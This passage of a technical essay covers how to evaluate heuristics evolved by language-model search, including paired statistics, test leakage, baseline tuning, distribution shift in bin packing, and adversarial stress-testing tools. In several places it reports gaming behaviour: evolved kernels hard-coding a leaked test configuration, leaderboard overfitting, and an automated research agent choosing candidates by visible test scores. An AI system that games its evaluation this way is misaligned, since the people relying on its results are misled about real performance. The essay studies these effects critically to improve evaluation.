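where $q$ is the share of instances on which the programs differ and $\Delta$ is the true mean difference. Hu and Tang use this formula for right-or-wrong answers. Here $q = 0.312$, so the standard deviation per list is at most 0.56 bins. The total size of 500 random items alone makes the number of bins vary by about 3.5 from list to list. To estimate the difference between the two rules to within 0.05 bins with 95% confidence, a tester who ran each rule on its own separate lists would need about 37,000 lists per rule. Running both on the same lists reduces this to about 480.

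Many papers run both programs on the same instances but publish only the two averages, so readers cannot calculate the standard error of the paired differences. Papers could solve this by including a table of the differences, or at least the mean difference with its standard error and the counts of wins, ties and losses.

#### Spread, seeds and failures

If a program makes random choices, the final test should repeat it with several seeds. The search is random too, so its results also vary between runs. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran each search three times. On a task about moving data between clouds, OpenEvolve's results with one model had a mean cost of 927 and a standard deviation of 171, so a single run could have looked much better or worse. Reporting only the best of several runs adds another round of selection. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony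 and colleagues (2026) found that papers in this area usually report one run at one budget. On one of their tasks, the search strategy that looked worst with one seed was the best with forty seeds.

The result should count crashes, timeouts and invalid answers, with a penalty fixed beforehand. If the average leaves them out, a program can score better by failing on hard instances. In an article for SIGOPS, a professional association for operating-systems researchers, the Berkeley team that wrote both "Barbarians" papers described a load balancer that appeared to perform well but was dropping some of the work.

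### How test instances leak

A final test set is fresh only if no information from it reached the search. Information could get in through the language model's training data. The OR-Library's packing lists have been public since the 1990s, so a model may have been trained on them and on papers that describe which methods do well on them. A short scoring function has little room to store the lists, but the model could still have learned that item sizes run from 20 to 100 and that bins hold 150.

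Models can also reproduce published algorithms from their training data. When OpenEvolve produced the SMF rule for online transaction scheduling, Cheng and colleagues thought the model had probably trained on the paper that introduced it. They were less worried about the offline result, for which they knew of no published solution. New lists from the generator would not expose this contamination, because a memorized algorithm works as well on new lists as on old ones. The contamination weakens a claim that the model discovered the algorithm, but not a claim about how well the algorithm performs. For recorded data, a tester can use instances that appeared after the model's training ended, as Gideoni and colleagues did with the 2025 competition.

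The task description can also leak test instances. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, used language models to evolve GPU kernels and tested the winners on a configuration that the search had never measured. Three task descriptions disclosed that configuration by mistake, and some winning kernels had a separate branch for it. Gallego repeated the searches with and without the disclosure, and all four cases of hard-coding disappeared without it. On one task, the winner's speed on the final test fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times that of the starting program.

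Repeated submissions to a public leaderboard leak information even if the instances stay secret. A team that submits a hundred programs and publishes the best has used the test set for selection. Gallego proved that after $k$ comparisons on $N$ instances, each returning a single bit of feedback, the score can exceed its true value by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/N}$ if programs can recognise individual instances. Limiting submissions and hiding small differences in score both reduce $k$.

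Automated researchers may also choose a candidate by its final test results if they can see them. In an experiment in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a system called Agent Laboratory picked the candidate with the best training and validation results in 78.5% of 200 trials. When the researchers reversed the test scores, so that this candidate had the worst score, the share fell to 43.5%. The simplest protection is to keep the final test set on a machine that the system can't reach.

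Less obviously, the test is too easy when related instances are divided between the development set and the final set. For example, two workload traces from the same servers on the same day are nearly duplicates. It is safer to split such data by server or by date.

Developers of these systems now recommend many of the same precautions. *Barbarians at the Gate* listed overfitting as a common failure of such searches and advised broad test sets that include edge cases. *Let the Barbarians In* added separate validation sets and a penalty on code length, which also fits the description-length bound. It found that too much feedback can hurt. In a cloud-scheduling task, showing the model its five worst scenarios cut costs by 13.0%, compared with 10.2% when it saw a detailed breakdown of every trace and 7.7% when it saw only the total. The main search on that task used 30% of the traces for feedback,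 but the final result was measured on the full set, which appears to include that 30%. Testing on only the other 70% would have been cleaner.

### Giving the baseline the same chance

Testing on fresh instances removes luck from a comparison, but the comparison is still unfair if the baseline wasn't tuned on the same data. The search that produced an evolved rule may have made up to a million attempts to fit the distribution. Beating an untuned baseline therefore shows only that some adaptation to the data helps, and a far simpler method might have done just as well if it had been tuned too.

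Much of the work in these searches is ordinary tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues analysed 121 runs and found that the most common type of edit was changing numerical constants. On the mathematical tasks, they took one program from the middle of a run and tuned only its constants, using 24 calls to the evaluator. This often matched the run's best score. If the baseline keeps its default constants, a gain from tuning can easily be mistaken for a new algorithm.

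A fair comparison requires tuning the baseline on the same development instances and stating the number of evaluator calls used. It also includes simple specialists such as the two-threshold packing rule, which have a few settings and exploit an obvious regularity in the data. Tuning is also a search, so it biases the baseline's development score upward, by about 3.2$s$ with a thousand equally good settings. Both programs therefore need a score on the final set.

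For claims about speed, the baseline should run on the same machine as the new code. In *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, Woolf (2026) has coding agents time the existing code on inputs of several sizes before they change anything, and uses a benchmarking tool that checks whether a difference is larger than the noise.

A claim that the evolutionary method itself is valuable also needs a baseline that samples many programs from the same language model and keeps the best. Gideoni and colleagues compared this baseline with ShinkaEvolve on ten contest problems, allowing each method 50 programs per problem, and plain sampling won on eight. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of \$20 each, plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and a slightly more elaborate version, which showed the model random earlier programs, did so on six. They could afford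 only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so those counts are uncertain. The methods' prompts also have to be equal. ShinkaEvolve reached a published circle-packing result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them.

The search takes time and money for model calls, evaluator runs, failed attempts and human work. Cheng and colleagues report searches that took a few hours and cost at most \$30, not counting the researchers' work on prompts and evaluators, which took from a few hours to a few days. This time and money matter little if a company runs the program for years on stable data, but much more if it needs a new search whenever the data changes.

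If a tuned simple rule closes the gap on the final set, the evolved program's extra complexity brings no measurable benefit on that distribution. The gain over the untuned baseline is real, but it comes from fitting the distribution, and most users would be better off with the simple rule because it is easier to check and retune. The search may still have been useful, since people can learn from the evolved program which simple rule to try. If a gap remains, the evolved program does something that the tuned rules cannot. This result is stronger evidence if those rules were good, because a rule with one more setting might close the gap.

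## Change the distribution and the size of the instances

A program that exploits regularities in the instance generator can still do well on the tests in the previous section, because fresh instances from the same generator share those regularities. A shift test changes the generator and measures how much of the program's lead remains.

### Designing the test

It is best to begin with small changes, because they make it easier to trace a loss to its cause.

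1. Vary one parameter of the generator at a time and keep the others at their development values. For FunSearch's uniform packing lists, these parameters are the smallest item, the largest item and the bin capacity.
2. Change the family of distributions, if possible without changing the mean or the spread. Sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 23, so a bell curve with those two values would change little except the shape.
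3. Change the size, using instances several times smaller and several times larger than those in development.
4. Use instances recorded in practice, in the order in which they arrived. They may differ from the generator's output in ways that nobody thought to vary.

Both programs should run on the same instances at every setting, and the plot should show the difference between their scores. The evolved program's score alone is hard to interpret because the instances become easier or harder as the generator changes. A second baseline, retuned at each setting, shows how much a specialised rule could gain there.

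Writing down a prediction first also helps. If c12 wins because it avoids leaving gaps too small for any item, its lead should shrink as the smallest item falls below 20 and more of those gaps become usable. If the lead stays the same, the explanation is incomplete.

### Reading the curve

The published results for c12 already provide one such curve, with the number of items on the horizontal axis. A simple formula that uses Herrmann and Pallez's break-even point of about 90 items fits them well:

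$$\text{bins saved} \approx \frac{n}{90} - 1.$$

| Items per list | Bins saved, from the published results | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 250 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

c12 saves about one bin for every 90 items and loses about one bin to the unfinished bins at the end of the list. As a share of all bins, the saving levels off at about 2.8%. The curve therefore supports extrapolating to longer lists from this generator.

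A lead that peaks at the development setting and shrinks on either side of it suggests that the program is specialised for that setting. A sudden drop in the lead often comes from a constant in the code, such as a threshold or an array dimension. If the lead shrinks steadily as instances grow, the program may have improved only on small instances, and a test at one size would have missed this.

Multiplying every item size and the bin capacity by ten should make no difference, because the packing problem stays the same, as if the sizes were measured in millimetres instead of centimetres. Best-Fit makes the same choices after this change, but c12 does not. On the list 90, 45, 60, 100 with bins of 150, c12 needed two bins. On the list 900, 450, 600, 1000 with bins of 1,500, it needs three. It puts the 450 in with the 900, because it treats all gaps of 22 or more as tied and picks the earliest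 bin, and the 600 and the 1000 then need a bin each. With units this fine, almost every gap is at least 22, so c12 behaves much like First-Fit.

The packing experiments in *RAISE* contain a larger test of this kind. They cover five families of item sizes (uniform, normal, lognormal, exponential and triangular), three list lengths and four capacities. Item sizes grow in proportion to the capacity, so going from bins of 100 to bins of 400 mostly changes the units. The table gives the waste (the percentage of bins used beyond the lower bound), averaged over the five families.

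| Rule | 1,000 items, bins of 100 | 1,000 items, bins of 400 | 10,000 items, bins of 100 | 10,000 items, bins of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-Fit | 2.65% | 2.64% | 1.61% | 1.73% |
| Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) | 6.27% | 8.76% | 3.04% | 4.16% |
| MoH | 6.22% | 13.02% | 1.94% | 4.20% |
| RAISE | 2.74% | 2.74% | 1.31% | 1.57% |

The MoH system develops rules on more than one distribution so that they will generalise. Its rule still wastes twice as much with the larger capacity as with the smaller one, while the waste from Best-Fit and the RAISE rule hardly changes. The RAISE rule measures the gap an item would leave as a fraction of the space in the bin, which is the same in any units.

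### Ten rules on twelve packing benchmarks

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared five evolved packing rules with five hand-designed ones on a much wider range of lists, with 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Bin capacities ran from 50 to 1.5 million, and list lengths from 27 items to a million. Many of the datasets were built for offline packing, so they shuffled the items in those. They left out OR1 and OR2 because FunSearch's development lists came from the same distributions.

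Two of the evolved rules were c12 and c14, which the study calls FS1 and FSW. A third, FS2, is another FunSearch rule and was evolved on the same kind of uniform lists as FS1. The other two, EoH and EoC, come from the Evolution of Heuristics project and were evolved on Weibull lists. The hand-designed rules were Best-Fit, First-Fit, Worst-Fit, Almost Worst-Fit (which prefers the second-emptiest bin) and Next-Fit (which keeps only one bin open).

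Best-Fit ranked first, with the lowest average excess on all but two of the datasets, and FS1 ranked second. EoC came fourth and was the best rule on the one dataset with Weibull item sizes. FS2 was the best on a dataset with capacities of 100 to 150, close to the 150 of its development lists, but ranked eighth overall. (The study's conclusion gives eighth place to EoH instead.)

FSW came last on every dataset. On average, it used 113.21% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% more for Best-Fit. This is probably partly because FSW searches for exact fits, which are rare when a bin holds thousands of units.

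FS1's second place is weaker evidence of generality than it appears. Nine of the 12 datasets have capacities of at least 1,000. With such fine units, FS1 scores nearly all gaps alike and packs much like First-Fit, so it may have done well because it lost most of its special features. The ranking also depends on the choice of datasets, since three of the five evolved rules were specialized for Weibull sizes and only one dataset had such sizes.

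Sim and colleagues also ran an automatic tuner on the constants in the evolved rules. It changed their average excess over the whole collection by no more than 2.5%, and they concluded that the rules are too specialised for tuning to help. But they tuned each rule on five lists from its original distribution, so the experiment does not test whether retuning for a new distribution would work. Herrmann and Pallez did retune their two-threshold rule for a new distribution, and it recovered. Tuning on only five lists can also make a rule worse. On OR4, it raised FS1's excess from 2.47% to 5.16%, worse than Best-Fit's 4.94%.

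### A map of where each rule wins

Averages over datasets do not show which kinds of list suit which rule. Instance space analysis, a method developed by Smith-Miles and Muñoz, describes each instance by numerical features and plots it as a point on a two-dimensional map, where instances with similar features lie close together. Marking each point with the algorithm that performed best on it shows where each algorithm is strong.

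Sim and colleagues made their map in three steps.

1. They drew item sizes uniformly from 20 to 100 and used an evolutionary algorithm to rearrange the items until one chosen rule needed fewer bins than all nine others. They collected 100 such lists for every rule except Next-Fit, for which they found none.
2. They treated each of the 900 lists as a time series, calculated 209 features of it and kept the ten most useful.
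3. They projected the ten features onto a plane in a way that makes features and performance change as steadily as possible across the map.

The lists won by evolved rules were mostly in a different area from those won by hand-designed rules, with some overlap in the middle. Rules evolved on Weibull lists won in different areas from rules evolved on uniform lists, and each of the three Weibull rules won in its own area. The lists won by FS1 and FS2 were in the same region as those won by Best-Fit.

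The map shows that the rules have different strengths, but not how often a user would meet each kind of list, because the search designed every list on the map for one rule to win. The map also covers only one distribution of item sizes, and the distribution had a large effect on the ranking. Sim and colleagues counted how often each rule came within 1% of the winner on the lists it had not won.

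| Rule | Evolved lists | Independent datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FS2 | 28% | 27% |
| FS1 | 20% | 30% |
| Best-Fit | 12% | 40% |
| EoC | 10% | 13% |
| First-Fit | 9% | 20% |
| FSW | 0% | 0.07% |

FS2 came first on the evolved lists, although it had ranked eighth by average excess on the independent datasets. Both FS1 and FS2 had evolved on items of sizes 20 to 100, and the map's lists changed only the order of items in that range. These two rules therefore performed well on unusual orders but not always on new sizes.

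The right-hand column also shows that FS2 came close to the winner elsewhere more often than First-Fit did, so its poor average there must come from large losses on some of the remaining lists. A shift test that reports only the mean, or only the share of near-wins, would hide one of these facts.

### Searching near the development distribution

RAISE, which adds hard instances to its evaluator during the search, looks for a heuristic $h$ that solves

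$$\max_h \; \min_{s' \in B_\varepsilon(S)} \mathrm{eval}(h, s'),$$

where $S$ is the set of development instances and $B_\varepsilon(S)$ contains every instance within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. With $\varepsilon = 0$, only the development instances count. With a very large $\varepsilon$, the aim would be the best worst case over all instances. The limit keeps the search on plausible shifts, unlike the unrestricted adversarial search in the next section.

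For packing, RAISE starts with five lists of 5,000 items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution. A language model writes new rules as usual, and every five generations a separate program searches for a weakness in the current best rule.

1. It creates eight candidate distributions of item sizes. Each is a mixture of nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items or two separate peaks, and 18 numbers set the mixture, the details of the shapes and the list length.
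2. If a candidate is further than $\varepsilon$ from the nearest development instance, the program moves it back to that distance.
3. It generates a list from each candidate, runs the best rule on it, and breeds new candidates from the half that did the most damage. It does this for four rounds.
4. It adds the worst list to the evaluator's set, and all the rules get new scores.

The evaluator uses the mean score over this growing set because the minimum made selection unstable. The result therefore only approximates the formula above.

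With lists of 5,000 items and bins of 200, the RAISE rule wasted 1.67% on average over the five families, compared with 4.78% for EoH and 1.95% for Best-Fit. The paper's abstract states that earlier methods "degrade by up to 19×" under distribution shift. That figure is the ratio of EoH's waste on exponential lists (5.303%) to RAISE's (0.273%), so it does not measure how much worse EoH did than its own development score. Best-Fit, which needs no search, wasted 0.300% on those lists.

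RAISE's lead over Best-Fit is also less secure than its lead over other evolved rules. The 1.67% is the best result from four values of $\varepsilon$ tried on the test distributions. The other three values gave 1.93%, 2.02% and 2.86%, and the last two results are worse than Best-Fit's. On lists of 1,000 items, Best-Fit did better at three of the four capacities.

RAISE's waste averaged 1.95% across all the packing tests, and 3.60% without the adversarial search. Without the step that moves candidates back towards the development lists, it rose to 5.96%, apparently because the rules adapted to extreme lists at the expense of normal ones. But without the check on distance, waste was only 2.01%, so it is unclear how much the distance limit itself contributes.

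Even with the extra search, a run with 1,000 calls to GPT-5-mini costs about \$1.79, almost the same as EoH, and takes about two hours. It needs roughly 17,900 test runs of candidate rules, compared with 5,000 for EoH, but these use only ordinary processors. Sim and colleagues had argued that specialised rules must justify the considerable cost of finding them, and quoted \$800 to \$1,400 for a FunSearch experiment. That objection is much weaker at current prices, but discovering too late that a rule does not transfer is as harmful as before.

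An evolved rule can still outperform classical rules after a shift. *RAISE* includes a job-shop scheduling test, in which jobs of uncertain length compete for machines. EoH evolved its rule on 10 machines with uniformly distributed durations. Over five families of duration distributions, the rule's average schedule length was 1.228 times the lower bound, compared with 1.356 for the best of three classical rules. With 20 machines, the figures were 1.254 and 1.396. RAISE improved on EoH only slightly, to 1.227 and 1.239. However, durations ran from 1 to 99 in every test, so the tests did not include a change of units.

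### Keeping several specialists

Another response to specialisation is to keep several rules and choose between them. EoH-S, a successor to EoH, uses 128 varied instances to evolve a set of rules with complementary strengths. *RAISE* tested only the top rule from that set, which wasted 1.83% in the setting where RAISE wasted 1.67%. The comparison therefore does not show how well the whole set performs. InstSpecHH divides a problem into subclasses by instance features and evolves a separate heuristic for each.

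For an offline problem, a user can run every rule and keep the best solution. In online packing, the user has to place each item before seeing the rest of the list, so choosing a rule would mean guessing the distribution from past data or from the first items, and the guess can be wrong.

A learned selector can also fail under a shift. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) describes a test in which a model was trained on 23 of 24 optimisation functions and made predictions for the one left out. Fit was measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The median $R^2$ was negative in all 36 conditions, ranging from −0.94 to −0.16, so the predictions were typically worse than always predicting the average. A claim about a set of specialists therefore needs a shift test of the complete system, including the selector.

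### Programs that kept their lead

Several recent programs have done well on instances that differ from anything used to develop them. The broadest results are in Baek's *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), which used no evolutionary search. For each problem class, Baek gave OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol a mathematical description with broad parameter ranges but no example instances. The model returned one algorithm for the class, and Baek ran that code unchanged on published benchmarks. The benchmarks covered inventory control, queueing and assortment optimisation (choosing which products to offer).

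The comparison was demanding because the baseline on each instance was the best of the methods in the original benchmark paper. The new algorithm's mean result was better than this baseline or within 0.1% of it in all ten problem classes. In seven classes, the algorithm was no worse on any instance, with the same 0.1% margin. On six queueing networks, its costs were on average 5% lower than those of policies that earlier researchers had trained separately for each network.

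Baek then ran the same code on inventory problems with new demand levels, penalties and delivery times. The code beat the best tuned benchmark policy on every problem. On some of them, an algorithm from an older model, gpt-5.1, had average costs nearly double the benchmark's.

The assortment results are weaker evidence. In one class, all 628 published instances had only two distinct patterns of customer preference, which made the exact optimum easy to find. The algorithm also matched the comparison method on new instances without this regularity, but a simple greedy search could solve those too. Baek notes that the model may have seen the benchmarks during training.

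The breadth of the problem class greatly affected performance. When Baek asked a model for one algorithm for all queueing networks up to a certain size, the algorithm's cost on one small network was 98% above the optimum. Given a description of that type of network, the model wrote an algorithm whose cost was within 0.003% of the optimum.

A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and its heuristic estimates how far away the goal is. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) evolved heuristics on ten problems from each of ten domains and tested them on eight other domains. The best evolved heuristic solved 368 of 720 tasks, while the best of 19 hand-designed heuristics solved 352.

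This lead is probably somewhat inflated, because Gestrin and Seipp chose the heuristics they highlight partly by their test results. The other three solved 352, 333 and 306 tasks. The last of these had the highest training score of all their evolved programs, yet nine of the hand-designed heuristics solved more tasks. The experiment shows that an evolved heuristic can transfer to new domains, but the training score was a poor guide to which heuristics would transfer.

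Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, developed solvers on one year's SAT Competition instances and tested them on the next year's. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers entered in the 2024 competition and rewrote the code over 70 cycles, using only the 400 instances from 2024 as a benchmark. On the 2025 instances, three of its solvers solved 347, 345 and 344, compared with 334 and 331 for that year's top two entrants. Yu and colleagues ran all the solvers on their own machines, where the two entrants solved a few more instances than in the official competition.

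They do not explain how they picked these three solvers, so selection may account for part of the lead, though all three beat the winner by at least ten instances. The shift is moderate, since both sets come from the same competition. Gains can vary much more between particular collections. AutoSAT, a system by Yiwen Sun and colleagues that improves a solver's heuristics, beat the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 datasets but beat Kissat, a leading modern solver, on only four.

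According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the 2026 competition had separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, and these solvers could not win the regular prizes. The winner of the regular main track solved 276 instances, the research group SAtRes reported in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). This number can't be compared with SATLUTION's 347, because the instances were different.

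### Why some programs transfer

The programs differ most clearly in how they handle the features that change. c12's thresholds stay the same whatever the capacity and the item sizes. Baek's inventory algorithm receives the demand, costs and delivery time as inputs, then runs simulations for a few seconds to set the stock target and safety margin in its ordering rule. It also specialises, but it does so afresh for each instance. Gestrin and Seipp's heuristics similarly calculate their estimates from the formal description of the task.

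Developing an algorithm on varied instances probably also helps. Yu and colleagues' search used 400 instances from many applications, and Gestrin and Seipp's used ten domains, while c14 evolved on five lists from a single distribution. But MoH's rule did poorly on new packing lists even though it was developed on more varied instances, and EoH's scheduling rule transferred well even though it was developed on one distribution.

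The starting point matters too. SATLUTION modified solvers that already worked on a wide range of formulas, and its rules forbade optimisations for particular instances. FunSearch also started from a good general rule, Best-Fit, but its evaluator did not penalise the loss of that generality.

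## Search for inputs on which the new program loses

A program can pass every test on random instances, including shifted ones, and still fail badly on a few inputs. Testers have to search for these inputs deliberately, because random sampling may take far too long to produce one.

### How much a clean random test rules out

Suppose a program fails on a fraction $p$ of the instances that a generator produces. The chance that $n$ independent instances include no failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$, which drops below 5% once $pn$ exceeds $\ln 20 \approx 3$. So a tester who sees no failure in $n$ random instances can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

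After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a scheduler that makes 100,000 decisions a day could still fail 300 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thorough the detection methods were. This applies to programs too, since an evaluator that records only the number of bins will not detect that a program has become a hundred times slower.

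The limit also applies only to the generator's distribution. c12 evolved on items of sizes 20 to 100, so lists from that generator would never reveal its poor performance on items of size 10.

### Defining the target

Let $V$ be the set of valid instances, $p'$ the new program and $p$ the baseline. With $c$ as the cost, the search looks for

$$\max_{x \in V} \; \left[c(p', x) - c(p, x)\right].$$

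Differences tend to grow with the size of the instance, so testers usually fix the size or use the ratio of the two costs.

An input on which the new program does worse than the baseline refutes the claim that it is never worse, and the tester only has to run both programs to find one. The tester can also replace $c(p,x)$ with the optimal cost. Any input on which the new program's cost exceeds the optimum then gives a lower bound on its worst-case ratio, but the tester has to solve each instance exactly, which can be slow.

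The choice of $V$ also affects the worst result a search finds. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) searched for bad inputs to first-fit decreasing among lists that fit into six bins. On the worst list it found, first-fit decreasing used eight bins. When the search allowed at most 20 items, with sizes in steps of 5% of a bin, the worst result was seven bins.

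Two heuristics will often each beat the other on some inputs. Namyar and colleagues compared two schedulers for network packets, SP-PIFO and AIFO, by counting how often an urgent packet had to queue behind less urgent ones. On one sequence of 18 packets, AIFO had 37 such cases and SP-PIFO had 6. On another, SP-PIFO had 24 and AIFO had 11. Searching only for inputs on which one scheduler loses would have made that scheduler look clearly inferior.

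A single bad input can also be hard to learn from. In *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain*, Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues (2024) describe four items that take up 1%, 49%, 51% and 51% of a bin. First-Fit puts the 1% and 49% items together and then needs a new bin for each 51% item, so it uses three bins. Two are enough, because each of the smaller items fits beside a 51% item.

The sizes 30, 30, 60, 60 cause the same loss, so it requires neither the tiny item nor sizes close to half a bin. For sizes $a, b, c, c$, First-Fit wastes a bin whenever $c$ is more than half a bin and $a$ and $b$ each fit beside $c$ separately but not together.

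The XPlain tool searches for whole regions like this one. It expands a bad input into a region of similar inputs and checks statistically that losses are larger inside the region than outside. It then compares the heuristic's decisions with the optimal ones on thousands of samples from the region to show where they differ.

### AIChilles

In *AICHILLES*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for weaknesses in evolved programs for computer systems. They used three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram), two language models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and five tasks, and kept the highest-scoring program for each combination, 30 in all. The baseline for each program was the human-designed program for the same task. Their tool, AIChilles, has four steps.

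1. It works out which workloads are valid. A parser extracts constants and default values from the evaluator's code, and a language model infers the allowed ranges and the constraints between them. For example, a model that has to run on one GPU must fit in that GPU's memory. If the original program fails on a sampled workload, the tool revises the rules.
2. It runs a separate search for each of four types of weakness. A single search for all four tended to find one crash and then produce variations of it.
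3. It runs the evolved program on each new workload and counts how often each line of code executes. If the pattern is new, it runs the original program too and compares the results. It keeps the workload with the largest loss for each pattern.
4. It groups the bad workloads by the function that dominates the evolved program's execution, and counts each group as one weakness. A language model then writes an explanation, but it has no say in whether the weakness exists.

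| Type | Condition on some valid workload | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | The evolved program exceeds the original's time by more than a set factor | 25 |
| Memory | It exceeds the original's peak memory by more than a set factor | 11 |
| Correctness | It crashes or returns an invalid result, and the original does not | 7 |
| Solution quality | It gets a lower score than the original | 6 |

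The search found 49 weaknesses, but 36 of them are about time or memory. Most of the original programs are short greedy rules, so a more thorough program will often be slower on large workloads, and some users would accept that for better solutions. In only six cases is the weakness a worse solution. The search probably missed more of these, given how easily First-Fit and Best-Fit beat each other on different inputs.

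Zhou and colleagues also ran random testing, two standard automated testing methods and a single language-model agent for six hours each, with the same information about valid workloads. None found a loss of solution quality. Such losses often depended on a particular combination of parameters, so changing one parameter at a time did not reveal them. On three of the tasks, AIChilles took 20 to 30 minutes to find everything it reported.

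### How the evolved programs failed

One of the five tasks is to distribute language models across a group of GPUs. Each model needs memory for the requests it is serving, and the aim is to keep the ratio of request load to free memory low on the GPU where it is highest. The original 45-line program takes the models in order of load and puts each on the GPU with the lowest current ratio.

OpenEvolve's 66-line version multiplies load by model size to rank the models. This worked well on the benchmark, but small, busy models may be placed only after the best spots are taken, so the program can do worse than the original when there are many such models. It also checks all the other GPUs for every GPU it considers, so with $M$ models and $G$ GPUs, the work grows like $MG^2$ instead of $MG$.

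Engram's 456-line version tries many orders and placement rules, then tries to improve each result by swapping models between GPUs. It scored higher on the benchmark, but it becomes very slow on large clusters, and the load may have changed by the time it finishes. In their manual analysis, Zhou and colleagues also describe how its local search can get stuck in poor placements, although the automated search found no loss of quality for any Engram program.

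Another task concerns mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks called experts. Operators run several replicas of the busiest experts to spread the work. The original program assigns replicas one at a time, always to the expert with the highest load per replica, and updates the loads after each step.

The program that AdaEvolve produced with Claude Opus 4.6 hands out replicas in batches. In its last phase, it lists the 20 busiest experts and gives one replica to each. With 8 experts and 288 replicas, the list has only 8 entries, so the program crashes when it tries to read 20.

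Batches can also make the balance worse when nothing crashes. Suppose three experts have loads of 100, 10 and 10, with one replica each, and there are three more replicas to hand out. The original program gives all three to the first expert, which lowers its load per replica to 25. A batch of three gives one to each expert, which lowers the first expert's load per replica only to 50.

In transaction scheduling, the original program keeps one partial schedule and samples a fixed number of candidates for the next position. The program AdaEvolve generated with GPT-5 stores every partial schedule it scores, so its memory use grows as it searches. It also resets its count of failed attempts after every improvement, so that part of the search has no fixed limit. This program had five of the time weaknesses and four of the memory weaknesses.

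### Putting the check inside the search

Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent these weaknesses, using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. In one version, the prompt warned about all four types. In another, they ran AIChilles for 100 iterations on every candidate. If it found a bad workload, they set the candidate's score to −100 and gave the workload to the language model as feedback.

| Task | Original program | AdaEvolve | With a warning in the prompt | With AIChilles in the loop |
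|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model placement | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 |
| Expert balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 |
| Ordering data for language-model queries | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| Data transfer between clouds (cost, lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

Despite the warning, each of the five resulting programs had at least one type of weakness, and all four types occurred among them. With AIChilles in the loop, the final programs had no weakness that the tool could find, but the gain fell from about 20% to zero in model placement and from about 50% to 3.9% in transaction scheduling.

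Much of the original gain in those two tasks therefore came from programs that failed the check. A large, robust gain may still be possible. A slowdown on an unusually large workload received the same penalty as a crash, so the search had to discard programs that some users would have been happy to run.

The expert balancing score improved from 0.141 to 0.153. The feedback may have steered the search away from shortcuts that also hurt the benchmark score. But each setting has only one score, and such searches vary from run to run, so the improvement could also be luck.

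The final programs were also selected for passing this test, so a search with a different method, or at least a longer search with new seeds, would be a fairer final check.

### Robusta and the tools behind it

Robusta also uses adversarial inputs as feedback. It builds on tools that networking researchers developed to analyse human-designed heuristics, in particular MetaOpt, which Namyar and colleagues introduced in 2023.

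One of their test cases was demand pinning, a rule that Microsoft used to route traffic between its data centres. It sends every small demand along its shortest path, then routes the large ones optimally over the remaining capacity. Suppose the links from A to B and from B to C can each carry 100 units, and a longer route from A to C can carry 50. The demands are 50 units from A to C, 100 from A to B and 100 from B to C. If the rule pins the first demand to the path through B, only 50 units of each of the other two demands fit, for a total of 150. Sending the first demand along the longer route would allow all 250.

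To find such cases in large networks, MetaOpt treats the search as a nested optimisation problem. The outer problem is to choose the demands, and the inner problems are to compute what the heuristic and the optimal method would do with them. Standard solvers can't handle this nesting, so where necessary MetaOpt replaces an inner problem with equations that hold only at its solution. The gaps it found between the two methods were 1.7 to 17 times as large as the largest found by random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing, which only try inputs and observe the results.

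On a network of 197 nodes, MetaOpt found demands for which pinning carried less traffic than the optimum, with a gap equal to 33.9% of the network's total capacity. When Namyar and colleagues allowed large demands only between nearby nodes, as is typical of real traffic, the gap was still 33.4%. The bad inputs had small demands between distant nodes in common. Pinning only the demands between nearby nodes made the gap 12.5 times smaller.

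MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of the heuristic, which rarely exists for an evolved program. Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization*, introduced MetaEase, which analyses the heuristic's source code instead. It finds an input for each path through the program, then searches from each input for larger gaps between the heuristic and the optimal method. These gaps were up to 44 times as large as those found from random starting points. In a small routing example, hill climbing found no gap in four 20-minute runs from random starts, but found a large one in five minutes from a carefully chosen start. MetaEase still needs a model or an implementation of the optimal method, and MIT EECS's *Method for stress-testing cloud computing algorithms helps avoid network failures* lists categorical inputs and larger problems as future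 work.

*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) describes Robusta, a FunSearch-style search that started from the demand pinning heuristic. Robusta used MetaOpt and XPlain to find five regions where pinning does badly, and evolved a separate heuristic for each. The language model's prompt included bad inputs from the region and suggestions for improvement that another model had derived from them. In a one-step comparison, these suggestions helped more than raw examples or explanations, which made the prompt longer.

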